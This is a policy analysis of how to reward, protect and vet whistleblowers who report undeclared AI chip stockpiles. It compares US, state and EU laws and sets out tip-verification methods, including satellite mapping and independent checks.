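A fixed payment is smaller than a share of the fine when the owner is rich, but an informant can work it out in advance and does not have to wait for a fine. The engineer would break even on $5 million if the chance of payment were 18 per cent. An authority could also offer the larger of the fixed payment and a share of the fine, so that staff at rich companies would not lose from the change.

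Inspectors would have to test the chips as well as count them, given the replicas that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. The authority would also need money for rewards before any fines arrived. The $100 million reserve in the House texts would cover twenty payments of $5 million, but the fund would start empty, so BIS would have to pay the first rewards from its ordinary budget. One $5 million payment would equal 9 per cent of the annual enforcement budget that CNAS reported.

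#### Interim payments

An authority that prefers to pay a share of the fine can still advance part of the award. Suppose the engineer expects a $5 million award but has only a 10 per cent chance of receiving it, because so many cases fail or end without a collectable fine. The offer is then worth $500,000. If there is a 30 per cent chance that inspectors will confirm the chips, the authority could pay $2 million when they do and the other $3 million after the fine. The total award would be the same, but the offer would now be worth $900,000, which equals the engineer's expected loss.

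This goes further than the IRS's early payments, because the authority would sometimes pay $2 million in a case that never produced a fine. That may be a fair price for finding the chips. The Senate text would not permit such a payment, because it requires a fine for any award and makes the award a share of the money collected.

#### Leniency for participants

Insiders who helped to hide a stockpile fear prison as well as dismissal. A bookkeeper might think that reporting would raise the chance of prison by 40 percentage points, and might be willing to give up $5 million to avoid a prison sentence. That adds $2 million to the expected cost of reporting. With a 10 per cent chance of payment, the award would have to be $20 million higher to make up for it. A promise not to prosecute removes this cost without any payment.

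The Senate text neither excludes participants from awards nor protects them from prosecution. Cartel cases offer a useful precedent, since the first member to confess to competition authorities can often escape punishment. The same rule for chips would protect the first participant who reported a stockpile before the authority knew of it, stopped taking part and gave full evidence. Participants who reported later could get a lighter sentence. Each participant would then have to worry that another would report first, which might make people less willing to join such a scheme.

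### Staged violations

A reward may tempt someone to create a violation in order to report it. An account manager could push a doubtful order through, wait for the chips to be diverted and claim a share of the fine. The SEC's factors include the informant's guilt, but the four in the Senate text do not. BIS's only remedy would be to use its discretion to pay the account manager nothing.

Kean's original bill is worse on this point because it combines the same four factors with a duty to pay, so BIS might have to give the organiser of a diversion at least 10 per cent of the fine. His June revision lets BIS consider additional factors, so BIS could reduce the award, but apparently not below 10 per cent if the organiser was the only informant. A chip rule with mandatory awards therefore needs an express exclusion for anyone who planned or caused the violation.

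Declarations are easier to exploit, because the employee who fills in the form could leave out 1,000 chips, report the omission and collect $500,000 in fixed payments, even if nobody else at the company meant to hide anything. An authority should not pay people for reporting errors in declarations that they prepared or approved, unless a superior ordered the false entry. It could also make fixed payments only where someone in charge knew that the chips were missing from the declaration, though proving this would take longer than counting chips.

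Owners might try the same trick with an accomplice. They could not profit from a share of their own fine, because they would pay the whole fine to get back at most 30 per cent, but they could profit from a fixed payment. At $500 a chip, an owner who omitted 10,000 chips, had a friend report them and persuaded the authority to issue only a warning would keep the chips and share $5 million with the friend. The authority can prevent this by setting a minimum fine or requiring forfeiture, so that the owner always loses more than the informant gains. The payment should also follow the chips' current value, because a flat $500 would eventually exceed what old chips were worth, and owners could then make money by having someone report them.

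Delay is a milder form of the same problem. Suppose an informant knows of a $10 million diversion. The maximum fine is $20 million, and the top award for a prompt report is $6 million. If the informant waits until the diversion reaches $40 million, the maximum fine is $80 million, and even the lowest award is $8 million. The Act makes timeliness a factor in the award, but here the informant gains by waiting even after the largest possible reduction. A simple remedy is to exclude from the award calculation any chips that arrived after the informant could reasonably have reported.

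Interim payments may go out before investigators discover that a case was staged, so the authority should keep the advance well below the full award and be able to recover it. Leniency could let an organiser recruit others and then escape punishment by reporting them first. Refusing leniency to organisers would avoid that, but it would also discourage the people with the best information from reporting. Offering organisers protection from prosecution but no money seems a reasonable compromise.

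### What the agency gains

The fund would give BIS a reason to welcome tips and to acknowledge when they helped, because fines from cases that began with a whistleblower would pay for BIS's investigations.

BIS would also gain by paying informants as little as possible. On a $100 million fine, an award of 10 per cent instead of 30 would leave $20 million more in the fund, which is more than a third of the enforcement budget that CNAS reported. BIS could spend that money on enforcement once it had paid all outstanding awards. Officials may well set awards fairly anyway, but informants would have to trust them to do so. An office with no claim on the surplus should therefore decide the awards.

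A fund that depends on fines also gives investigators a reason to pursue rich defendants. They may choose a large company with a paperwork violation over a shell company with 5,000 chips in a warehouse. Fixed payments could make this worse, since each payment for chips whose owner can't pay a fine would shrink the fund. The agency would also have a motive to dispute the chip count. A separate appropriation for fixed payments would remove much of the conflict, and so would a rule that an inspector's signed count triggers the payment automatically. Interim payments need the same trigger, or the agency could hold them back until it was sure of a fine.

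Leniency means that the agency collects less in fines and prosecutors charge fewer people. BIS also cannot promise leniency on its own, because the Justice Department decides whom to charge. A bookkeeper would be foolish to confess to one department when its promise does not bind the other, so the protection has to be in the statute or in a published policy signed by both the Commerce and Justice Departments.

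### Reports inside the company

Fixed payments would discourage employees from telling their company about honest mistakes that it could quickly correct. A technician who notices 200 chips missing from the declaration could get $100,000 for telling the authority, but perhaps nothing for telling the company's compliance office.

Kean's bill includes a finding that rewards may encourage firms to police themselves. The Senate text drops that finding and gives informants no financial reason to report internally first, apart from the 120-day exception for compliance staff. Dey and colleagues saw no fall in internal complaints when qui tam rewards rose, but those rewards came from large frauds. A payment for every missing chip would also reward reports of small clerical errors.

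One solution is to pay for internal reports too. If the company corrected its declaration within 30 days of the technician's report, it would pay a small late fee instead of a fine, and the technician would get a quarter of the fixed payment, or $25,000. If it did not, the technician could go to the authority and claim the full $100,000. The authority would date the claim from the internal report, so a colleague who went straight to the authority in the meantime could not take the award.

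This dating rule matters even more for leniency. If only the first participant to reach the authority escapes prosecution, someone who raises the matter internally gives colleagues time to get there first. The date of the internal report should therefore also count for leniency, provided the person goes to the authority within a short fixed period.

Employees should be eligible for the full award whether or not they report internally first, because a dishonest owner could use the 30 days to move the chips. Some employees who suspect a deliberate omission will go straight to the authority over what turns out to be an honest mistake, and companies will complain. But the authority can withdraw a fine imposed for a mistake, while it may never find the chips again if a guilty owner has a month's warning.

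## Protecting employees who report

Legal protection lowers the reward that an insider needs, because it makes retaliation rarer or less harmful. The engineer in the earlier example has a 60 per cent chance of losing $1.5 million in pay, and needs a $9 million award to break even when the chance of payment is 10 per cent. If the law let the engineer sue for twice the lost wages, the claim after two years without a $300,000 salary would be $1.2 million. With a 40 per cent chance of winning, the right to sue would be worth $480,000 if the engineer lost the pay. The expected loss would fall from $900,000 to $612,000, and the break-even award to about $6.1 million. The 40 per cent is a guess, and a badly written law could make it much lower.

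### What a dismissed employee could claim

The U.S. Senate-passed version of the Stop Stealing our Chips Act forbids employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a whistleblower because of a lawful report. The report can go to the employer, a law enforcement agency or BIS. The ban also protects people who testify or help with an investigation.

The Act lets the employee sue in federal court, so that enforcing the ban does not depend on an overstretched agency alone. An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, which stops the employer from permanently removing a witness. The employer must also pay twice the lost wages, with interest, and the employee's legal costs. If the employer did not have to cover legal costs, a technician who had lost $40,000 in wages would struggle to find a lawyer, because the case might cost more than that.

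The compensation stops at the judgment, although the qui tam whistleblowers whom Dey and colleagues followed were still earning less ten years later. New York's general whistleblower law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) is better on this point because it lets a court award future pay in place of reinstatement. The court can also award punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

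The time limits in the chips bill are generous compared with New York's two years, but they are badly worded. An employee cannot sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" three years after learning the relevant facts, and never after ten years. If an employer dismisses a technician in January 2027 and the technician knows why at once, the technician has until January 2030 if the earlier limit applies, or January 2033 if the later one does. The later limit probably applies, since the ten-year limit would otherwise never matter, but a careful lawyer would sue within three years.

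Proving that the report caused the dismissal is often harder than meeting a deadline. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company says she discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and in most such disputes the employer holds the records.

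Unlike the chips bill, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, eases this burden. In the text published by FindLaw, an employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can also stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to report. A chip law should copy both rules.

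The chips bill may also fail to protect people who report only to their employer. It mentions internal reports, but defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Secretary. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court applied a similar definition in the Dodd-Frank Act literally and denied protection to a man who had complained only to his company. On that reading, Supermicro's compliance staff would have had no claim under the bill if the company had dismissed them for holding up shipments. Congress could avoid this by defining a whistleblower in retaliation cases as anyone who reports to an employer or an authority.

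### Who may learn the informant's name

Confidentiality can prevent retaliation that a lawsuit could only compensate for afterward. The chips bill forbids Commerce Department staff to disclose anything that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity, and it exempts such information from freedom-of-information requests. This protection can end if the case reaches a public proceeding and the defendant is entitled to the evidence. The Attorney General can also show the evidence to a grand jury, or to potential witnesses and defendants during a criminal investigation.

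BIS may share the same information with other federal agencies, regulators and foreign police. American recipients must keep it as confidential as the Commerce Department does. Foreign police only have to give whatever assurances the Commerce Secretary considers appropriate.

Some sharing is unavoidable when chips cross borders, as the Singapore fraud case showed. But foreign police can often search a warehouse without knowing who reported it. The bill does not require BIS to withhold the informant's name, ask for consent or tell the informant that it has shared the information. A freight clerk in Malaysia who signs a report therefore cannot stop it from reaching a local officer who knows the employer. The clerk would be safer reporting anonymously, because BIS would have no name to pass on. A better rule would require BIS to get the informant's written consent before sending identifying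 details abroad.

An anonymous report can still identify its author. If it lists serial numbers from a room that only four people can enter, the owner can narrow the source to those four. The chips bill restricts officials but does not stop an employer from looking for the source. SB 53 has the same weakness, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. It requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel but does not expressly forbid them from finding out who used it.

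The California Attorney General's existing hotline must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review of a report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). LawAI's further criticism, that California's official channels have no confidentiality requirement, is therefore not quite right. But the duty the analysis describes does not extend beyond that review, so an informant may still reasonably hesitate to give a name.

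### Contracts and trade-secret claims

Employers can discourage reports by having staff sign non-disclosure agreements, either long before there is anything to report or when they leave. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, which a technician at an unknown chip reseller could not count on.

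The chips bill does not address non-disclosure agreements or contracts that send disputes to private arbitration. An employer could therefore argue that a dismissed employee who had signed an arbitration agreement had given up the right to go to court. SB 53 forbids AI developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting. According to PolicyRisk, the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would invalidate agreements to waive its protections or to arbitrate first.

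The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals, including contractors, from liability under American trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a US official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover reports to journalists or the Malaysian police, and it may not prevent a suit for breach of contract. A chip law could rule out such suits by cancelling any contract term that prevents or punishes a report to the authority.

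### A technician who knows of 5,000 undeclared chips

Suppose a data-centre technician sees 5,000 AI chips that the owner has not reported to any authority. No law yet requires the owner to declare them, so the technician has no violation to report unless the owner has broken some other rule, such as an export control. The last column of the table assumes that such a law exists.

| Law | Are contractors covered? | Could the technician safely report the chips today? | With a duty to declare |
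|---|---|---|---|
| Senate chips bill (proposed) | Unclear | Not applicable; if enacted, only for diversion | Only if the duty is part of export-control law |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Not for the missing declaration alone |
| California's general law | No | Only if the chips break another law | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | It protects no one from retaliation | No | No |
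| New York's general law | Yes | Only if the employer is breaking another law | Yes, if the employer is the violator |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Not applicable; if enacted, probably not | Probably, if the chips are used to build or run AI |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Yes | No, unless the chips are part of another breach | Yes, if the duty is in the AI Act |

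#### California

SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two, OpenAI and xAI. A cloud company that rented out 5,000 undeclared chips could fall outside the law.

Even at a covered company, the law's special protections apply only to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who installs servers probably does not qualify. The reported danger must also involve a foreseeable risk that, in a single incident, an AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Stored chips fall far short of that threshold, but they might become reportable indirectly if the hidden cluster violated commitments in a large developer's published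 safety framework.

California's older whistleblower law is more useful. It protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of the law. If Congress required owners to declare their chips, this law would already protect an employee in California who reported an omission. But it does not cover contractors. The original SB 53 would have covered them, but legislators removed them in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The threat of a private lawsuit deters retaliation more than California's fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation and would hardly trouble an owner of 5,000 chips worth $150 million.

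#### New York

The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI models, originally had a section protecting employees, contractors and subcontractors. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its list of incidents does not include undeclared stockpiles, and state officials may choose whether to review these reports.

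New York's general law makes up for much of this. It covers former employees and independent contractors who have no staff of their own, and it applies to violations of any federal, state or local law. Employees must normally give a supervisor a chance to correct the problem before they go to an authority. They can skip this step if they reasonably believe it would lead to concealment, which is the obvious risk with hidden chips.

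However, the report must concern the employer's own conduct. A technician at a company that rents out data-centre space might report that a customer left 5,000 chips off a declaration. Because the violator is the customer, the law may offer no remedy if the employer dismisses the technician to keep the customer's business.

#### The federal proposal

Six senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve its proposals. The Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and its ban on retaliation covers blacklisting and the terms of a contractor's work. The chips bill mentions only "employment", which leaves it unclear whether contractors are covered. Using the Act's wording would fix this.

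The AI bill protects reports of two kinds of problem, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. An "AI violation" means breaking federal law while building or deploying AI, or failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger. If federal law required owners to declare their chips, failing to declare 5,000 chips that were training a model would probably be an AI violation. Failing to declare the same chips in storage might not be, since nobody would be using them to build or deploy AI.

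#### The European Union

The EU covers the widest range of people. Its Whistleblower Directive protects employees, the self-employed and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, as well as relatives who might face retaliation in their own jobs. Since 2 August 2026, these protections have applied to reports of breaches of the EU AI Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that the Act also lets people complain to the national authorities that supervise AI products.

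But the AI Act does not require anyone to declare chips. It requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and to document the computing resources used. The technician could therefore report the 5,000 chips if the developer had trained such a model on them and concealed it, but would need to know what the chips were used for.

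The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Informants can use it to report anonymously in any official EU language and to answer follow-up questions. The tool gives them a safe way to reach the right officials, but those officials would have no breach to investigate if the only complaint was that an owner had not declared its chips.

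#### What the technician has to believe

A duty to declare would fill the largest gap in most of these laws, but it might still leave the technician unprotected. California and New York protect only employees who reasonably believe their report reveals a violation or a serious danger. A technician who has not seen the owner's declaration may have no belief about whether the 5,000 chips are legal, so the employer could argue that the law does not apply.

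A chip law should therefore protect any truthful report to the authority about where chips are and how many there are. Reporting chips that the owner has already declared does little harm.

### Where protection runs out

#### Workers in other countries

Foreigners could claim rewards under the chips bill, but they would have to sue in an American court to enforce its ban on retaliation. The bill does not say that the ban applies abroad, and American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. In 2014 a federal appeals court used this presumption to reject a Dodd-Frank retaliation claim by Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer who had worked for Siemens in China. A Malaysian trucking company could therefore probably dismiss a driver for reporting to BIS without violating the ban.

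State laws have a similar limit. According to LawAI, California's whistleblower rules govern employment contracts under Californian law, so a technician at a Californian developer's data centre in Texas may not be covered. The EU Directive protects people who report inside the company, to designated authorities in the EU or, in some circumstances, to the public, so an employee in Germany who went straight to BIS might lose its protection.

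Congress could state that the ban on retaliation applies to foreign employers that handle controlled chips, but an American judgment may be hard to enforce in Malaysia. A more practical option is for BIS to make export licences conditional on a promise not to retaliate, and to refuse further licences to buyers that break it. This would work on a cloud company that wants more chips, but not on a smuggler who never applies for a licence.

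#### Resellers that vanish

A small reseller may close before a court hears the employee's case, leaving the employee with no job to return to and nobody to collect double wages from. The chips bill's fund can pay for activities that support whistleblower protection, but the examples given are investigating reports, training staff and keeping records. Using the fund to pay what a closed company owes the employee would require a broad reading of that wording.

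Congress could explicitly allow the government to pay doubled back-pay awards to employees who suffer retaliation. A technician who lost $80,000 in wages would receive $160,000, and 20 such awards would cost $3.2 million. The government could then try to recover the money from the people who ran the reseller. Making those people personally liable would also give them a reason not to retaliate.

#### Immigration status

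Employers have more power over staff whose right to remain in the country depends on their job. An engineer on an H-1B visa, which American employers sponsor for skilled foreign workers, generally has up to 60 days after dismissal to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A retaliation suit can take years, and even an engineer who wins must have permission to work in the United States again before being reinstated.

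New York treats it as retaliation if an employer threatens to report an employee, or a member of the employee's family, to the immigration authorities. That helps, but an employer does not need to make a threat, because dismissal starts the 60-day grace period for workers on visas. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States reserves for people who help with criminal or terrorism cases. The law limits these to 250 a year, and a law enforcement agency has to request them. It would be simpler to let dismissed whistleblowers stay and work until a court has decided their claim.

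#### Classified work

Some large clusters will serve military or intelligence agencies, and staff there may commit a crime by describing them to the wrong official. The chips bill protects only a "lawful act", so a contractor who entered classified details on BIS's public website would probably have no protection. The employer may also respond by trying to have the contractor's security clearance withdrawn. Since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have generally refused to review the merits of clearance decisions. Without a clearance, the contractor could not do classified work, even with a legal right to return to the job.

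Bommasani and colleagues point out that employees of intelligence agencies have their own whistleblower laws. Those laws were not written for chip declarations, so a chip authority would need a separate channel for classified reports and officials cleared to receive them. Employees also need to know whether government clusters are exempt from declaration, because otherwise they could risk their security clearances to report something legal.

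### Employers' objections

Companies worry about losing secrets. Someone who knows where 5,000 chips are may also know the site's layout, customers and security arrangements, all valuable to a thief or a competitor. SB 53 addresses this by exempting whistleblowers' reports from California's public-records law. Officials must also "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to another agency.

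A chip law could also limit what employees may hand over. The technician should be free to give an address, a date and a count, and to show a supporting photograph or delivery note, but would not need to copy customers' files. With that limit, the objection is weak, because an honest owner would already have told the authority where the chips were. The objection is stronger when an employee makes the information public. SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent, and that seems a reasonable default for chips as long as the official channel works.

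The second worry is false accusations. The chips bill protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who report information they know to be false. It also lets BIS stop accepting reports from anyone who has repeatedly sent reports that were not credible. New York goes further by letting a court order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the employee's suit had no basis in law or fact. A technician may be unable to take even a small risk of owing those fees, so a chip law should reserve that penalty for people who lied.

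A law that leaves out contractors would fail to protect some of the people most likely to have seen the chips. Bommasani and colleagues note that covering contractors might require companies to set up additional reporting channels and legal arrangements. The expense of this comes mostly from running internal channels. A legislature could limit those channels to employees and still forbid owners to punish contractors for going to the authority, which would cost an honest owner almost nothing.

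## Receiving tips from insiders and the public, and checking them

Rewards and legal protection may bring in tips, but staff then have to read them and decide where to send inspectors. Beri and Baker relay criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. With 25,000 tips and 40 staff, each person would handle 625 a year, or nearly three every working day. An office looking for hidden chips would probably receive fewer tips, but some would need a quick response because the chips were about to be moved.

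### From the first message to an inspection

Informants first need a safe way to write to the office. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, for example, lets people report anonymously and gives them a secure inbox where officials post questions and progress updates.

Two-way contact matters because a first report usually leaves something out. If a technician writes that forty racks went into a building in March, the office will want to know whether the racks are still there. Losing touch can also cost informants money. In fiscal year 2024 the IRS closed 25 claims that were ready for a decision or payment because it could not reach the people who had filed them.

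The European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool is only for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, such as employees, contractors and shareholders, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Others can use the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details. A chip office should offer anonymity to everyone, because an electrician or neighbour who reports a warehouse may have as much to fear from its owner as an employee does.

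Software that promises anonymity can expose its users. *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), a Nuclear Threat Initiative report on using public information to check arms agreements, gives the example of Haystack, a program for evading censorship in Iran during the 2009 protests. The US government praised Haystack and licensed its export, but it allowed others to identify its users. A chip office should therefore pay outside experts to attack its tip portal before the portal opens, and should also accept tips by letter and phone.

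A reviewer then decides whether the tip is worth checking, based on whether it concerns enough chips to fall under the declaration rules, whether it gives a place and a date, and how the informant knows. If the owner has already declared the same chips at the same address, the reviewer can close the case in minutes. The IRS takes 14 days on average to process a new submission, and the Senate's chips bill would give BIS 60 days to judge whether a tip is credible. A report that chips will be moved tomorrow needs attention the same day, while a report about an installed cluster can wait a week or two.

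The next step is to check the tip against evidence that does not come from the informant. Wasil and colleagues list several sources a government can use without the owner's cooperation, including satellite and infrared images, electricity data, customs records and banks' reports of suspicious payments. Suppose an informant reports 5,000 H100s in a warehouse. The office can ask the manufacturer who bought them, customs whether they crossed a border, and the grid operator how much power the building can draw. Running that many chips takes about 6 MW, so if the building has only a 0.5 MW connection, it is very unlikely that they are all running. They could still be stored there in crates, so the office should keep the tip open.

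If the evidence supports the tip, the office requests an inspection. Depending on the country, it may need the owner's consent, a court order or the agreement of a foreign government. The request should rely as much as possible on purchase or customs records, so that fewer people need to see the informant's report.

Finally, the office should keep informants updated on their case. A 2019 law requires the IRS to notify informants within 60 days of referring their claim for an audit, and again within 60 days of the taxpayer paying. The IRS sent 5,646 of these notices in fiscal year 2024. Informants can also ask what stage their case has reached. These updates could reassure witnesses who doubt that anyone will act, but a chip office should reveal only the stage of a case. If it said it had closed a case because the owner had declared the chips, a company could report a rival's address to find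 out whether the rival kept chips there.

### What makes a tip useful and what could expose its author

According to the IRS, the most valuable submissions are specific, timely, significant and credible. For hidden chips, that means details the office can compare with other records. But the same details can help the chips' owner work out who sent the tip.

| Detail in the tip | What the office can compare it with | How it could expose the informant |
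|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | The maker's sales records, the owner's declaration | Few people may have had access to the machines |
| Photographs | Satellite images, building plans | The angle, the time, or location data stored in the file |
| Shipping papers | Customs and carriers' records | The owner may know who received each copy |
| Delivery dates and addresses | Carriers' records, invoices | Only one shift may have been at work |

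Serial numbers are probably the most useful detail in a tip. The office can check a number with the chip's maker without revealing where it came from, and someone inventing a story would struggle to supply real ones. Photographs are weaker evidence than they used to be, because anyone can now generate a convincing picture of a server room. Informants should also separate what they saw from what colleagues told them.

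The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests a clearing house, where a neutral moderator removes anything that identifies the informant before analysts see the report. In a chip office, a small team could keep the original report and give investigators only an address, an approximate date and a count. The Initiative concedes that anonymity and validation are not always compatible. For example, deleting a photograph's coordinates protects the photographer but destroys evidence of where the picture was taken. The small team could solve this by checking the coordinates itself and passing on only the result.

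The inspection can also expose the informant. Mixing it in with random inspections does little to prevent this. If there are 10,000 possible sites and the office inspects 100 at random each year, an owner can expect a random visit about once a century, so an owner with hidden chips will suspect a tip when inspectors arrive. It would be better to inspect every site that bought from the same dealer, or every building with the same discrepancy in its records. Inspectors should also check the whole site instead of going straight to the room the informant described. If the case reaches court and the law entitles the defendant to know about the tip, the office should disclose it and ask the judge to protect the informant's name. Concealing where the evidence came from could cause the case to fail.

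### What neighbours, traders and journalists can see

Outsiders are more likely to see signs of a data centre than the chips. A neighbour may notice building work, generator noise or a new substation. A utility worker may know how much power a customer has asked for and how much it uses. Both can notice sites too small for satellites to pick out, because they know what the building was before. Because factories and cold stores also need a lot of power, these tips can suggest where to look but prove little.

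People who watch the resale market see prices, quantities and sometimes serial numbers, but they would notice a stockpile only when its owner started selling. Journalists can search trade records and call data-centre operators, as Bloomberg did in the Megaspeed case.

Outsiders can help hold a company to its permit when the evidence is outdoors, as residents of Memphis, Tennessee, showed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its data centre there. In spring 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35, a count anyone could compare with the permitted number. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

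These observers mostly miss chips in storage. A neighbour may see only a delivery lorry. Customs records are the main exception, since they can show that chips arrived even if nobody installed them. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more chips than their declared data centres need. That could reveal a large imported stockpile, but not one bought from a domestic supplier.

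### How much computing power analysts have mapped

Open-source analysts, who work from public information, have mapped much more of the world's AI computing power in the past year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a map of 13 large American sites with about 15 per cent of the total. By 16 September 2026, the map covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46 per cent as of 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

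Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases. Its analysts then check satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Permits add details such as the number and size of the generators.

To estimate a site's power, the analysts count the cooling units and calculate

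computing power draw = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. They then divide by the power needed per chip, including its share of the server and other equipment, to estimate the number of chips. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit.

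Other estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch's analysts settled on 147 MW. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size.

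With this margin of error, if analysts estimate from the images that a data centre holds 100,000 chips, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000, even if they know the model. The owner could therefore leave tens of thousands of chips undeclared without the images clearly contradicting the declaration. Someone who had worked inside the data centre might know the number much more precisely.

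The map is also weakest where an owner would be most likely to hide chips. Epoch AI warns that the map misses many sites below 100 MW, and some buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. The Federation of American Scientists says ordinary satellite images show only the outside of a building and are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. Heat-sensing satellites may help detect sites that are running. SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can show details as small as 3.5 metres.

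Subtracting the chips at mapped sites from all the chips sold will not reveal a stockpile, because Epoch AI estimates that its map is missing between 21 and 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Most of that is probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has added yet.

Images are more useful once a tip supplies an address, because an analyst who knows where to look can test claims about the site at little cost. In April 2025, for example, the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that the steel was still only nearing completion in August.

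### Why a second check helps only if it is independent

Suppose the office receives 1,000 tips and 2 per cent are true, which gives 20 true tips and 980 false ones. The 2 per cent is a cautious guess, since 5 per cent of the claims the IRS closed in 2024 led to payment. The office then compares each tip with purchase records. If this check passes 80 per cent of true tips and 5 per cent of false ones, 16 true tips and 49 false ones remain, so only about 25 per cent of the remaining 65 tips are true.

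A second check that is just as accurate, and independent of the first, would leave about 13 true tips and 2 or 3 false ones. The share of true tips would rise to 84 per cent. In general, if a share *p* of tips is true and each check passes a share *t* of true tips and *f* of false ones, then after *n* independent checks

true tips / false tips = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (*t* / *f*)ⁿ.

Here *t* / *f* is 16, so the ratio of true to false tips goes from 1:49 to 16:49 after one check and to 256:49 after two.

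The second check adds much less if it uses the same source as the first. An investigator might confirm a tip in a trade database and then in a news article, without realising that the journalist used the same database. Any mistake in the database would then pass both checks. The table shows the result if the second check repeats the first for some tips and is independent for the rest.

| Tips for which the second check repeats the first | True tips left | False tips left | Share true |
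|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| 10% | 13.1 | 7.1 | 65% |
| 25% | 13.6 | 14.1 | 49% |
| 50% | 14.4 | 25.7 | 36% |
| All | 16 | 49 | 25% |

Even a 10 per cent overlap nearly triples the number of false tips that get through. The office should therefore ask where each piece of evidence originally came from before counting it as confirmation.

The second check also rejects about three true tips. The office would find 16 stockpiles if it inspected all 65 sites left after the first check, and about 13 if it inspected only the 15 left after the second. The extra 50 inspections may be worthwhile if each of the three additional stockpiles holds 10,000 chips, but 49 of the 65 owners would have done nothing wrong. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a voluntary visit after one check and seek a court order after two, unless the chips are about to move.

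### Deliberate falsehoods

#### Curveball

An Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, who later proved to be a fabricator, shows how a single source can mislead several agencies. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile units for making biological weapons. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which investigated American intelligence on Iraq, found in 2005 that he was the main source for this claim in an official US assessment of October 2002. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on CIA data that came mainly, and indirectly, from Curveball when he presented the claim to the UN in February 2003.

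The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005) describes the commission's evidence that one CIA officer warned the agency's deputy director that Curveball might be a fabricator. Another officer recalled warning the director, George Tenet, by phone at about midnight before Powell's speech. Tenet and the deputy director told the commission they did not remember the warnings. Curveball's German handlers later told the Los Angeles Times that his information was often vague, mostly second-hand and impossible to confirm. The commission criticised the Pentagon's human intelligence service for not even trying to validate his reports.

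The story passed from the Germans to American intelligence and then into Powell's speech, but repeating it added no evidence. This case belongs in the bottom row of the table above, where the second check adds nothing. A chip office can reduce this risk by recording the origin of every fact, having someone outside the investigation assess the informant, and sending inspectors to count the chips.

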